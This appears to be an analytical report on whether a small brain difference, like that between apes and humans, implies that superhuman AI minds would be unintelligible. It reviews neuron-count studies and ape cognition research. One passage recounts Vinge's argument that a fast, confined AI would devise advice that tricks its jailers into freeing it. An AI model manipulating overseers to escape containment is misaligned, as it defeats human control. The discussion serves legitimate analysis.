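# Small Hardware Differences, Gaps in Kind Between Minds, and Whether Superhuman Minds Would Be Intelligible

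## The two questions and the terms they need

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, and their brains have the same main parts and the same kinds of cell, but only humans prove theorems and build spacecraft. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that if a modest physical difference separates an animal that does mathematics from one that does not, a further modest difference might separate humans from an artificial mind. On this view, humans might be no more able to follow that mind's thinking than a chimpanzee is to follow a proof.

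This comparison raises two questions. The first is whether a mind could exceed the human mind in kind, doing things that humans could never do, and whether a fairly small physical difference would be enough for that. The second is whether humans could understand such a mind. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, though people tend to ask them together. Humans might not understand a machine that is no cleverer than they are, and they might understand a good deal about one that is much cleverer.

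### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

1. The brains of apes and humans differ little.
2. The abilities of apes and humans differ in kind: humans can do things that apes cannot do however long they try.
3. So a small difference between brains can produce a difference in kind between minds.
4. So a machine whose physical resources went somewhat beyond those of a human brain could stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees.
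5. So humans could not understand that machine.

The first two steps are factual claims, and evidence could overturn either. The other three are inferences, and each could be wrong even if all the steps before it are true.

Whether human and chimpanzee brains differ only a little depends on what the difference is compared with and how it is measured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* relies on the comparison with apes, puts the human brain at about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. That difference is small compared with the one between a brain and a data centre, but enormous compared with the one between two people's brains. Size is also a crude measure, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as big as a human's, and counting neurons gives a different result.

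Bostrom describes animals as lacking complex structured language, having no tool use or only rudimentary tool use, being severely restricted in long-term planning and being very limited in abstract reasoning. Only the first of these is a complete absence. "Rudimentary", "restricted" and "limited" describe having less of an ability, so a sceptic could accept the whole description and still hold that most of the gap in abilities is one of degree.

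Suppose the gap is one of kind. The third step then attributes it to the brain, but a human mathematician also has cumulative culture, which a chimpanzee lacks. Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows because each generation learns from the last and adds to it. Bostrom replies that many distinctively human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, while chimpanzees and dolphins that human instructors have trained intensively still fall far short. But he concedes in an endnote that an isolated band may have inherited its language and tools from a much larger population, and that even a band that was always isolated can draw on its ancestors. The trained dolphins are good evidence that a dolphin's brain is not enough, but the hunter-gatherers are weaker evidence that a human brain is enough, because every band inherits some knowledge from earlier generations.

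The fourth step assumes, perhaps wrongly, that what happened once can happen again. People who learn to read cross a line that separates them from those who can't. Some readers are faster or better read than others, but there is no second line of the same sort. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that understanding in general works this way and that humans have already crossed the only line. Bostrom's case for the other side is that the change from human to machine would be far larger than the change evolution made between ape and human. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter on the forms of superintelligence, lists components ten million times faster than neurons and signals that travel between them about two million times faster than in the brain. These figures show a larger difference in hardware, but they don't establish that there is another line to cross.

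As for the last step, a chimpanzee trying to make sense of a human can't ask for an explanation because it has no language. Humans trying to understand a machine would have language, writing and instruments, and could ask it questions. They might still fail, but the chimpanzee's failure is a poor guide to whether they would.

### Vinge's dog

An early and much-repeated version of the idea comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge was arguing against a proposal to keep superhuman machines safely locked up. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you do, he wrote, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with advice for them that happened to set you free. He called a mind like this, human in everything but its clock speed,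 weakly superhuman.

Strong superhumanity, as Vinge describes it, would be more than speed. He asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He plainly expects the answer no. He adds in parentheses that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. On this view, the dog lacks the right wiring, and no amount of time makes up for that.

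Nobody has run the experiment, so the dog is an appeal to intuition. The intuition seems sound for dogs but is harder to apply to humans, partly because of a remark Vinge makes about immortality in the same paper. He says that a mind which stays at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. If so, a human mind running alone at high speed also stalls eventually, though at a much higher level than the dog's. The thought experiment then shows that the two minds stall at different levels, which nobody doubted, and leaves open whether the human's limit is a barrier in the way the dog's is. Human civilisation, however, stores its results outside people's heads and keeps producing new people, so it has not relied on one fixed mind.

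Vinge is also not quite consistent about what speed can do. Speed alone is not enough in his dog example, but earlier in the paper it is enough to open a wide gap between minds. He says there that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, that humans pulled away by running "what if" simulations in their heads, and that machines running such simulations much faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.

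### Bostrom's three forms and two kinds of reach

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into finer categories. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A simulated human brain running at ten thousand times the normal rate would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom's example is a planet with a million times the Earth's population and no better technology. If one person in every ten billion is a genius like Newton, 700,000 such geniuses would be alive there at once.

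A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". This definition doesn't explain what "qualitatively" means, and Bostrom admits that the concept is murky. *Superintelligence 5* more plainly describes a mind that can do intellectual tasks that humans "just can't in practice", whether or not it is better at the things humans can do.

Bostrom tries to make the idea concrete with two comparisons. In the first, a quality superintelligence is at least as far above humans as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. This shows how big a gap he has in mind, but it cannot support the fourth step of the argument because it only restates that step as a definition. The second comparison gives some independent support. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, though they are normal in most other respects. Bostrom reasonably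 infers that at least some talents depend on specialised circuits rather than general brainpower, and that there may be talents for which no human has the circuits. He can only speculate about how much those missing talents would be worth. For instance, he wonders whether philosophy makes such slow progress because the human cortex is unsuited to it.

Bostrom (2009) distinguished faster processing from better architectures and learning algorithms in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He suggested that better architectures and algorithms might matter more, though they are harder to predict.

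He also distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do with its current abilities, from its indirect reach, which is what it could eventually do after building better minds. Any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. Humans have it too, if they manage to build any form of superintelligence.

The forms differ in direct reach. Speed helps most with tasks that require many steps in sequence, and numbers help with work that people can divide up. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a fast enough single mind could probably match a comparable collective on divisible work too, unless the collective succeeded because its members were varied. Quality would matter for problems that are hard to divide, where nobody can verify one part of the solution before the rest is in place and progress may need a new way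 of representing the whole problem.

A gap in kind between humans and a superhuman mind would be a gap in direct reach. The analogy with chimpanzees fails for indirect reach, because people would have built the machine (or built the thing that built it), whereas no chimpanzee set out to make a human. Building something doesn't guarantee understanding it, as farmers bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a machine's builders can keep its design and training records and run it again on the same input, and chimpanzees have no comparable way to study humans.

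### Hardware, learning, and what "cannot" means

A mind's hardware is its physical resources and wiring, meaning how many neurons it has, how they connect, how fast they work and how much they can store. In an artificial neural network, the counterpart of the neuron count is the number of parameters, which are the values that training sets. Learned content is what a mind acquires through training or experience. Hardware and learned content are fairly easy to separate in a network, because the number of parameters is hardware and their final values are learned. They are harder to separate in a brain, because learning changes the connections themselves, some within days. The wiring that counts as hardware therefore has to be the general plan laid down during growth, not the fine adjustments that come from learning a language or a trade.

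This report uses two measures of a mind's hardware. Information capacity is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. Working memory is the number of items it can hold and manipulate at once, which Bostrom puts at four or five for humans.

Two minds differ in degree when both can do a task but one does it faster, more often or on larger cases. For example, one person can multiply two-digit numbers in their head, while another can multiply four-digit numbers. Two minds differ in kind when one can do something that the other cannot do in practice, however long it tries. Humans can learn a proof that there is no largest prime number, and if chimpanzees really cannot, then humans and chimpanzees differ in kind.

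The phrase "however long it tries" raises a difficulty, because some tasks are beyond a person only because they lack the time. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader points out that copying out the contents of an ordinary computer's working memory by hand would probably take longer than a human life. Sixteen gigabytes of text, at two characters a second and without sleep, would take about 250 years. Failing to finish in a lifetime doesn't show that humans lack the ability to copy letters, since they could finish if they lived long enough.

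Bostrom discusses the same difficulty in an endnote. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which is the standard view, such a machine can compute anything that is computable. A person with unlimited paper and time could follow the rules by hand, and so could carry out any computation that a superintelligence can. This ability is called computational universality, and by this formal test no superintelligence differs in kind from a human mind.

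His answer is that what counts is what someone can do in practice, with finite memory and in reasonable time. Learning to follow the rules of a Turing machine does not enable a person to come up with general relativity. That seems right, and it means that a gap in kind, in Bostrom's sense, can be a gap in speed or memory that is too large for anyone to close. A calculation that needs a million years of pencil work is out of reach in practice, even though each line of it is easy. Even someone who finished it correctly might have no idea what it was about, so being able to carry out every computation does not obviously mean being able to understand everything.

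### Four senses of "unintelligible"

A mind can be unintelligible in four ways: people cannot predict its acts, cannot check its results, cannot acquire the concepts it uses, or cannot read its inner workings. Everyday examples of each show that one can be true without the others.

Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, has an entry on *Vingean uncertainty*, a term named after Vinge. It means being less confident about what a very capable program will do next, but more confident about where it will end up. For example, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have predicted its exact moves, but they knew the moves would tend towards a win. The entry explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

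Being unable to predict something is also weak evidence that it is smarter than you. According to AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, even someone who could place the ball to within the width of an atom could not predict its path to the nearest centimetre for twelve bounces. Yet a pinball machine has no mind, and its workings are in plain view. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a system that searches among options humans find hard to explore. Its strategies might be unpredictable even if it were less competent than a person overall.

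Being able to check someone's work is different from being able to predict what they will do or having the concepts they use. Suppose a woman who reads no Finnish pays for a Finnish translation of a letter she wrote. She knows what the translator is going to do and has every concept in the letter, but she cannot tell whether the translation is any good.

An example for concepts is a dog that may predict very well when its owner will leave for work and come home, but will never acquire the concept of a salary. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this kind of limit cognitive closure and thinks humans have such limits too. This is the most drastic of the four senses, and it seems to be the one people usually have in mind when they compare humans with chimpanzees.

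Inner workings are the exception, because people cannot read them even in one another. Most of us could predict what an old friend will order in a restaurant and give her reasons for it, but none of us could learn either from looking at her neurons.

The last step of the argument therefore contains four claims, and the chimpanzee example does not support them equally. A chimpanzee in a zoo may well learn when its keeper brings food, and it can check whether the food has arrived, but it presumably never grasps what a zoo is. Vinge closes with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown human comprehension, which covers all four senses. His early sign of the problem is much narrower. Science-fiction writers were finding that their most careful extrapolations ran into an opaque wall. This is a failure of prediction, so it is not evidence for the other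 three senses.

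## How human brains differ from ape brains, and people's brains from one another

The first step of the argument is that ape and human brains differ little. The number of neurons, the cells that process and pass on signals, is probably a better test of this than brain size, though neurons are surprisingly hard to count.

### Counting neurons

For half a century, neuroscientists believed that the human brain contains about 100 billion neurons (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells*, 2016). According to *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), by the Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely, no clear study supported that number. The standard method, stereology, was to count the cells in small samples of thin slices and extrapolate to the rest of the brain. The resulting estimates can be very inaccurate because neurons are much denser in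 some places than in others.

The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a different method, the isotropic fractionator, in 2005. As Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues describe it in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013), researchers cut the brain into pieces and grind each piece into an even suspension of cell nuclei. They stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, count them in a few small samples under a microscope, and scale the count up to the full volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells. To find what share of the cells are neurons, they use an antibody that sticks to a protein in neurons' nuclei.

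In 2009 Herculano-Houzel's group used this method on four men's brains and reported an average of 86 billion neurons, now the standard figure. Goriely objects that four brains are too few to support so exact a number. He calculated that the individual counts ranged from about 79 to 95 billion, and that the 95% confidence interval for the average in men was 73 to 99 billion. Lent's group later counted the neurons of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Lent's *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) defends the usual figure. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), von Bartheld has also answered Goriely, conceding that brains vary a good deal but maintaining that rough estimates are still useful.

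The dispute makes little difference to the comparison with apes. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* (Franchini and Pollard, 2015) gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla. Even the lowest of the nine human counts, 62 billion, is more than twice the chimpanzee figure.

The numbers for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, are less certain. Language, planning and abstract thought depend heavily on the cortex. Writers usually give humans about 16 billion cortical neurons and other great apes about 8 billion. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024), for instance, puts the human number at roughly twice that of other great apes. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) lists a count of 7.4 billion from one female chimpanzee and four human studies with conflicting results.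 The last column below shows each human average divided by the chimpanzee's 7.4 billion.

| Method | Human brains | Range (billions) | Average (billions) | Ratio to chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereology | 111 | 10–25 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
| Stereology | 94 | 14.7–32 | 21 | 2.8 |
| Isotropic fractionator | 4 | not listed | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| Isotropic fractionator | 43 | 7.2–14.4 | 10.2 | 1.4 |

The fractionator's figure of 16 billion comes from four brains. The much larger fractionator study, from 2023, puts the human average only about 40% above the chimpanzee's count. If later work confirms this lower average, either humans don't have twice as many cortical neurons as other apes, or the ape counts are also too high.

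Franchini and Pollard's much higher figure of 85 billion neurons for the human cortex is an error. In the same paragraph, they say that the cortex holds 20.9% of the brain's neurons, which would be about 18 billion.

### A large primate brain

Herculano-Houzel's best-known finding is that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 species of mammal. In most groups, species with more cortical neurons also have bigger neurons, so the cortex gains weight much faster than it gains neurons. Primate neurons stay nearly the same size. If *M* is the mass of the cortex and *N* its number of neurons, then

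*M* ∝ *N*^*a*,

where *a* is about 1.69 in other mammals and 1.09 in primates. A cortex with ten times as many neurons would therefore weigh about 49 times as much in other mammals but only about 12 times as much in primates.

Ribeiro and colleagues note that the human cortex has about as many neurons as expected for a primate cortex of its mass. They cut the right half of one woman's cortex into 101 slices to examine the prefrontal cortex, the front part that people often credit with human planning and reasoning. The relation between volume and number of neurons was the same there as almost everywhere else, but a larger share of connections than elsewhere ran through the white matter, the long fibres that link distant areas.

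Lancaster points out that the human brain fits the primate rule, with a typical number of neurons for its size, but is far larger than one would predict from the human body. The rule explains how so many neurons fit into a human head, and it suggests that evolution produced the human brain from an ape-like one largely by making more of what primates already had.

### Elephants and whales

The total number of neurons in a brain doesn't seem to explain why humans are cleverer than other animals, because elephants have more. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion in one adult male African elephant, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion neurons, though it weighed more than twice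 as much as a human's. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the huge cerebellum processes signals from the trunk, or the very low sounds elephants use to communicate.

They took the result as support for the view that intelligence depends on neurons in the cortex. That is reasonable, but they had earlier proposed the combined neuron count for cortex and cerebellum as the best guide, and the elephant scores far higher than humans on that measure. Since they narrowed the hypothesis after seeing the elephant result, the narrower version needs a test on another animal.

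Estimates of the number of cortical neurons in whales conflict. Researchers using stereology have reported about 13 billion in the minke whale, 15 billion in the harbour porpoise and over 37 billion in the pilot whale, the last more than twice the usual human figure. Herculano-Houzel's group, extrapolating from the whales' hoofed relatives on land, predicted only about 3 billion for the pilot whale. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) applied the fractionator to the right half of one minke whale's brain. They divided its cortex into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in all of them and doubled the total. This gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier minke estimate and fewer than any great ape has. They suspect that the stereological studies sampled too little tissue.

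The fourfold disagreement is odd because the two methods have given similar results on other brains. Counting a whole half-brain should be more reliable than extrapolating from samples, but this was one animal, and the group that counted it has long argued that cortical neurons explain intelligence. The minke is also a baleen whale, while pilot whales and orcas are toothed whales, which generally have larger brains for their body size. A fractionator count from one of them would be a harder test of the group's view. If the pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, the number alone can't explain why humans can do mathematics.

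### How a few genes could make many neurons

Doubling or tripling the number of neurons need not take much genetic change. In *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag (2020) write that humans have no more than 20,000 to 25,000 protein-coding genes, about as many as mice. They think the important differences lie mostly in gene regulation, meaning when, where and how strongly each gene is active.

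Neurons come from progenitor cells in the embryo. At first each progenitor divides into two progenitors, and later their descendants turn into neurons. One extra round of early division would double the pool of progenitors and so could double the number of neurons. Lancaster calculates that a human foetus must make almost 3 million extra neurons an hour, over about 112 days, to end up with 8 billion more than other great apes. She thinks a larger pool of progenitors and a longer period of production both contribute to the difference.

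Several genes could be responsible. ARHGAP11B, NOTCH2NL and SRGAP2 arose when older genes were duplicated in the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage. Changeux and colleagues list all three among the genes that regulate the growth of the cortex.

Other candidates are stretches of DNA that control genes without coding for proteins. Geneticists have catalogued nearly 2,700 non-coding stretches that hardly changed during most of mammalian evolution and then changed quickly in humans. Franchini and Pollard discuss an experiment by Boyd and colleagues on one of these, HARE5. The human version has ten mutations found only in humans, and the chimpanzee version has six found only in chimpanzees. Boyd's team made mice in which one version or the other controlled an extra copy of Fzd8, a gene active in brain development. In embryos with the human version, progenitors divided faster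 and the cortex grew larger.

Franchini and Pollard find the result suggestive but see several gaps. The two groups of mice may have carried different numbers of copies of the inserted DNA. The human mutations may not have caused the difference, since the chimpanzee's version had changed too. Nobody knew whether FZD8 is more active in human brains than in chimpanzee brains. The team looked at embryos, so they couldn't tell whether adult mice would have more neurons or behave differently.

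Changeux and colleagues report that rhesus monkeys carrying the human version of MCPH1, a gene that helps control brain size, had neurons that matured more slowly, relatively more grey matter and better working memory. So a single human gene may be able to improve a primate's mind, though better working memory is a difference of degree.

None of this establishes that a few changes were enough to make the human brain. Millions of genetic differences arose during human evolution, and Changeux and colleagues themselves take seriously the idea that a large fraction of all genes affects the brain's wiring. The mechanism isn't settled either. The human version of HARE5 made progenitors divide faster in mice, but in lab-grown clumps of brain tissue called organoids, human progenitors spent longer than chimpanzee ones in one phase of division.

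### Connections between neurons

According to Lancaster, human cortical neurons have longer and more branching dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, than chimpanzee neurons do in every area researchers have examined. She also says each has four times as many spines, the small swellings where dendrites receive many of their connections. With twice as many neurons as well, the human cortex would have about eight times as many connections. If those figures are right, counting neurons greatly understates the difference in hardware.

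Long-distance wiring differs too. Human language relies on Broca's area and Wernicke's area, which other primates also have. But Pittella reports that the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links them, is well developed in humans and much smaller in chimpanzees. He also describes a region involved in understanding language where the columns of cells are further apart on the left side of the brain than on the right in humans, but not in chimpanzees. The wider spacing leaves more room for connections.

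Changeux and colleagues propose that much of the human pattern of wiring follows from having a bigger brain. As a brain grows, each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others, and the cortex divides into more specialised areas. One recent map shows more than 180 areas in each human hemisphere, while a map of the macaque monkey's cortex shows 129. Changeux and colleagues admit that their proposal is partly speculative, because much of the evidence on human wiring comes from indirect imaging or from other animals.

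New types of cell seem a weaker explanation. Lancaster finds no type of neuron shown to be unique to humans. Some researchers once proposed von Economo neurons, but these were later found in other mammals. The rosehip neuron, a more recent candidate, may be unique to humans, but so far researchers have compared humans only with mice. Humans and the other great apes have the same cortical layers, with the same types of cell in similar proportions.

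### Differences among people

People's brains also vary widely. Pittella reports that brain weight ranged from 900 to 1,720 grams in a sample of 1,130 adults. In each of the three larger studies of cortical neurons, the highest count was at least twice the lowest. Two people can therefore differ in their number of cortical neurons by about as much as an average human differs from a chimpanzee.

The lowest human count, 7.2 billion, was slightly below the chimpanzee's 7.4 billion. Unless one of these counts is wrong or that person was severely impaired, the number of cortical neurons alone can't explain the difference between human and ape abilities. Whole-brain counts for humans and chimpanzees don't overlap like this. According to Darwinian Conservatism, people with Down's syndrome may have 40% fewer neurons than average, but they would still have about 52 billion, nearly twice the chimpanzee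 estimate.

Brain volume correlates only weakly with scores on intelligence tests. Some of the variation in size is associated with sex and height, and size may be a poor guide to the number of neurons. Goriely saw no clear relation between brain size and neuron count among the five women in Lent's study, a very small sample in which the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. Lancaster mentions studies that link intelligence to the thickness of the cortex's outer layers and the shape of its neurons, so connections may matter more than size among people too.

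### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks people overrate how much they differ from one another in intelligence. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he contrasts the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein, with a longer one that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee. On the longer scale, the village idiot and Einstein are close together, and the line continues far beyond both. If so, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes on his blog Slate Star Codex, a steadily improving machine might reach the level of an average person one day and Einstein's the next.

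How close together people are depends on whether one compares neuron counts by ratio or by difference. A chimpanzee has several hundred times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human has about three times as many as a chimpanzee. The highest of the nine human counts is only about one and a half times the lowest. These ratios fit Yudkowsky's picture, but the highest and lowest human counts differ by about 33 billion neurons, which is more than a chimpanzee has altogether. Alexander runs into the same problem when he compares brain size relative to body size. Neither neuron count nor relative brain size measures intelligence, so neither can show how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are.

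Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are nearly identical but denies that a machine would therefore quickly pass the human range. She argues that clever people may be better specimens of the same design. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some can barely move. A car that is slow because its fuel tank is broken might take only an afternoon to fix, because it already contains nearly all the design effort that a fast one needs. An inventor whose first home-made car is equally slow might be two centuries of work away from a rocket car.

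Her second argument comes from genetics. Harmful mutations keep appearing, and natural selection takes time to remove them. If many of them impair thinking, people will always vary in ability, however hard it would be to design a better brain, so the variation is no evidence that improvement is easy. Grace allows that the variation would be informative if the harm from a single mutation tended to match the difficulty of making a small improvement.

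Alexander isn't satisfied with this explanation, because it covers why people vary but not how that variation compares with the gap between a person and a mouse. He suggests that humans may be so far beyond other animals that even the human range is enormous. That would fit Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. But it would also mean that evolution raised intelligence greatly in a short time, which Alexander thinks suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

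Grace's reply works well against the comparison between the village idiot and Einstein, but it doesn't apply to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is a working example of a somewhat different design, not a faulty human brain, so we can learn something about what a change in design can do by comparing the two species. Grace accepts this in the comments under her post, where she attributes the gap between the best chimpanzee and the best human to design improvements.

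How small those improvements were depends on whether one compares the genetic instructions for building a brain or the finished brains. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar proteins and, as far as anyone knows, the same kinds of neuron in the same layout, so the instructions differ only slightly. The finished brains differ much more, since a human brain has two to three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and perhaps eight times as many connections in its cortex. The third step of the argument therefore needs rewording. A small change in the genes may have been enough to produce human abilities, but it did so through a large change in hardware.

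## What apes can and cannot do

The second step of the argument is that humans and apes differ in kind. Charles Darwin disagreed. He thought the difference was very large but still one of degree. In 1871 he wrote that humans and the higher animals have "no fundamental difference" in their mental faculties (quoted in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science). Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd?!*, quotes another passage from the same book, where Darwin calls the difference "enormous" even between the most advanced ape and a person who has no word for any number above four. Darwin added that it would still be immense if people improved an ape as much as they have improved the dog since it was a wolf.

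### Relations between relations

*Darwin's mistake* (2008), by Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, makes an ambitious case against Darwin. They accept that animals learn a great deal about relations they can see or hear, such as one fruit being bigger than another, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds look nothing like dogs. Penn and colleagues think this ability contributes to language, logic, explaining events by unseen causes, and thinking about other people's thoughts. If animals lack it, that single difference would explain much of the gap between their minds and ours.

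The standard laboratory test is a matching task. The animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and must choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If it sees a mixed pair, EF, it must choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans, a gorilla, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, by judging how varied the first display looks and picking another that looks about equally varied. The psychologist Edward Wasserman and his colleagues measured this variety as entropy. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of the icons in a display are of type *i*, the entropy in bits is

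*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. For two icons, the values are 0 and 1. An animal that relies on entropy should therefore do well with sixteen icons but have trouble recognising that two icons differ.

In 2001 Joël Fagot's group trained two baboons and two people to match displays of sixteen icons. Both species succeeded, even with icons they had never seen. When the researchers cut the first display to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were identical but fell to chance when they differed, as the entropy explanation predicts.

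This is good evidence about how two monkeys solved one task, but weaker evidence about apes. Three orangutans and a gorilla passed a two-object version without training in symbols. Penn and colleagues answer that no matching task can demonstrate a concept of sameness, because an animal could always pass by judging how varied the objects are. They may be right, but their argument leaves researchers with few ways to test the claim on an animal that can't talk.

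The published replies were mostly hostile. According to MindBlog's *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008), several commentators cited dolphins and birds as counterexamples. Others asked where the gap comes from. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, was convinced that animals don't handle such relations the way humans do, but asked whether external symbols, such as words, make the difference. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, pointed out that nobody knows which early experiences prepare children for this kind of reasoning, and that animals given the same experiences might do better.

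Some evidence supports both suggestions. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) reviews studies in which chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" passed harder relational tasks than chimpanzees that hadn't. Children under four also tend to pass only if an adult gives them a word for the relation. But symbols can't be necessary, since crows have matched displays by shape, colour and size without them.

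Despite their title, Penn and colleagues concluded in their response to the commentaries that their view was closer to Darwin's than many of their contemporaries' views were. They hold that human and animal abilities differ in kind, but they describe the mechanisms behind those abilities as differing in degree, in how closely a brain approximates a machine that manipulates symbols by rules. The argument about superhuman minds depends on this combination.

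### Learning and memory

Many other experiments compare how fast animals and people learn, or how much they can hold in mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi collected the following results.

| Task | Other primates | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the odd one out: trials to reach 90% correct | monkeys 3,508; chimpanzees 2,208 | ages 3–5: 203; age 6: 96 |
| Telling sequences apart: trials to reach 90% correct | macaques 400 | 30 |
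| Tapping back a sequence: longest one above chance | baboons 4 items | 6 items |
| Finding matching pairs of cards: number tracked | chimpanzees and macaques fewer than 4 | 12 |
| Six briefly flashed numerals: accuracy | chimpanzees 65% | 80% |

In the odd-one-out task, the animal sees three wooden objects on a board and finds food if it tips over the one that doesn't match. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. Chimpanzees learned the rule, but took about eleven times as many trials as children aged three to five. The children may have had an advantage unrelated to learning speed, since many would already know the word "different". Even without that advantage, the chimpanzees and children would differ only in degree, and any difference in kind here would be between chimpanzees and cats.

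A meta-analysis of 108 experiments on 14 species found that people needed far fewer trials than any other animal to reach the same accuracy in telling sequences apart. Rats took thousands of trials to do better than 50% at telling apart two sequences of three items. Pigeons reached 95% after 300 trials, and people were almost perfect after 10. Long-term memory differs at least as much. People can learn to recognise more than 2,500 pictures in a five-hour session, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

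The numeral task became famous as an apparent exception. Numerals flash up on a touchscreen for a fraction of a second, and the player must then touch the places where they were, in ascending order. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee did this better than university students. Critics objected that the chimpanzee had practised and the students hadn't, and people who later practised the task caught up. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe chimpanzees who trained four times a week for a year, with 50 trials a session, or about 10,000 trials in all. They then performed within the human range on five numerals and below it on six, which is impressive for chimpanzees but not superhuman.

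Apes have more trouble when a task involves several steps. In one puzzle-box experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages by watching others, but only children of three and four learned the third. In another experiment, the animal must push food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Chimpanzees learned to do this and could apply what they learned to similar tubes, but not to tubes that looked different. Children can manage rotated and rearranged tubes by the age of four or five. In the wild, chimpanzees use about twenty kinds of tool, but animals rarely use one tool to make another.

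Cantlon and Piantadosi take this pattern as a sign that humans simply have more information capacity. Whatever the cause, the results are hard to classify as only a difference in degree or only a difference in kind. A chimpanzee that solves two stages but never the third fails at a slightly longer version of something it can do, which suggests a difference in degree. If no amount of practice would enable it to solve the third stage, there is also a difference in kind, as defined here.

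### Language and calls

The best evidence that some gaps between minds don't close with practice comes from attempts to teach apes language. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to communicate by pointing at symbols on a keyboard and understood a good deal of spoken English. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh's team gave him and a two-year-old girl hundreds of unfamiliar spoken requests, and he carried out at least as many correctly as she did.

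Kanzi's understanding went beyond single words. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* examines his responses to pairs of requests that use the same words in a different order. He responded correctly both when asked to pour the Coke in the lemonade and when asked to pour the lemonade in the Coke. He also distinguished "Rose is gonna chase Kanzi" from "Kanzi is going to chase Rose", though in the second case he seemed to be waiting for Rose to run first.

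But Kanzi had trouble with phrases that joined two things with "and", and Cantlon and Piantadosi report that his own utterances were shorter than a two-year-old's. A two-year-old is just starting to talk, while Kanzi spent decades among people who used symbols with him. No ape has produced the long, nested sentences that ordinary children produce within a few years.

Wild bonobos might still have something like grammar of their own. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, distinguished two ways of combining meanings. In a trivial combination, the meanings add up, so a French dentist is both French and a dentist. In a nontrivial combination, one part changes the meaning of the other, so a future dentist isn't yet a dentist. Researchers had thought that animals lack nontrivial combinations. For each of 735 calls by 30 bonobos, Berthet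 and colleagues checked 336 features of the circumstances, such as what the caller was doing and how others responded. They then mapped the calls statistically, placing those made in similar circumstances close together. From the positions on this map, they concluded that every type of call occurs in at least one meaningful combination, and that three combinations are nontrivial.

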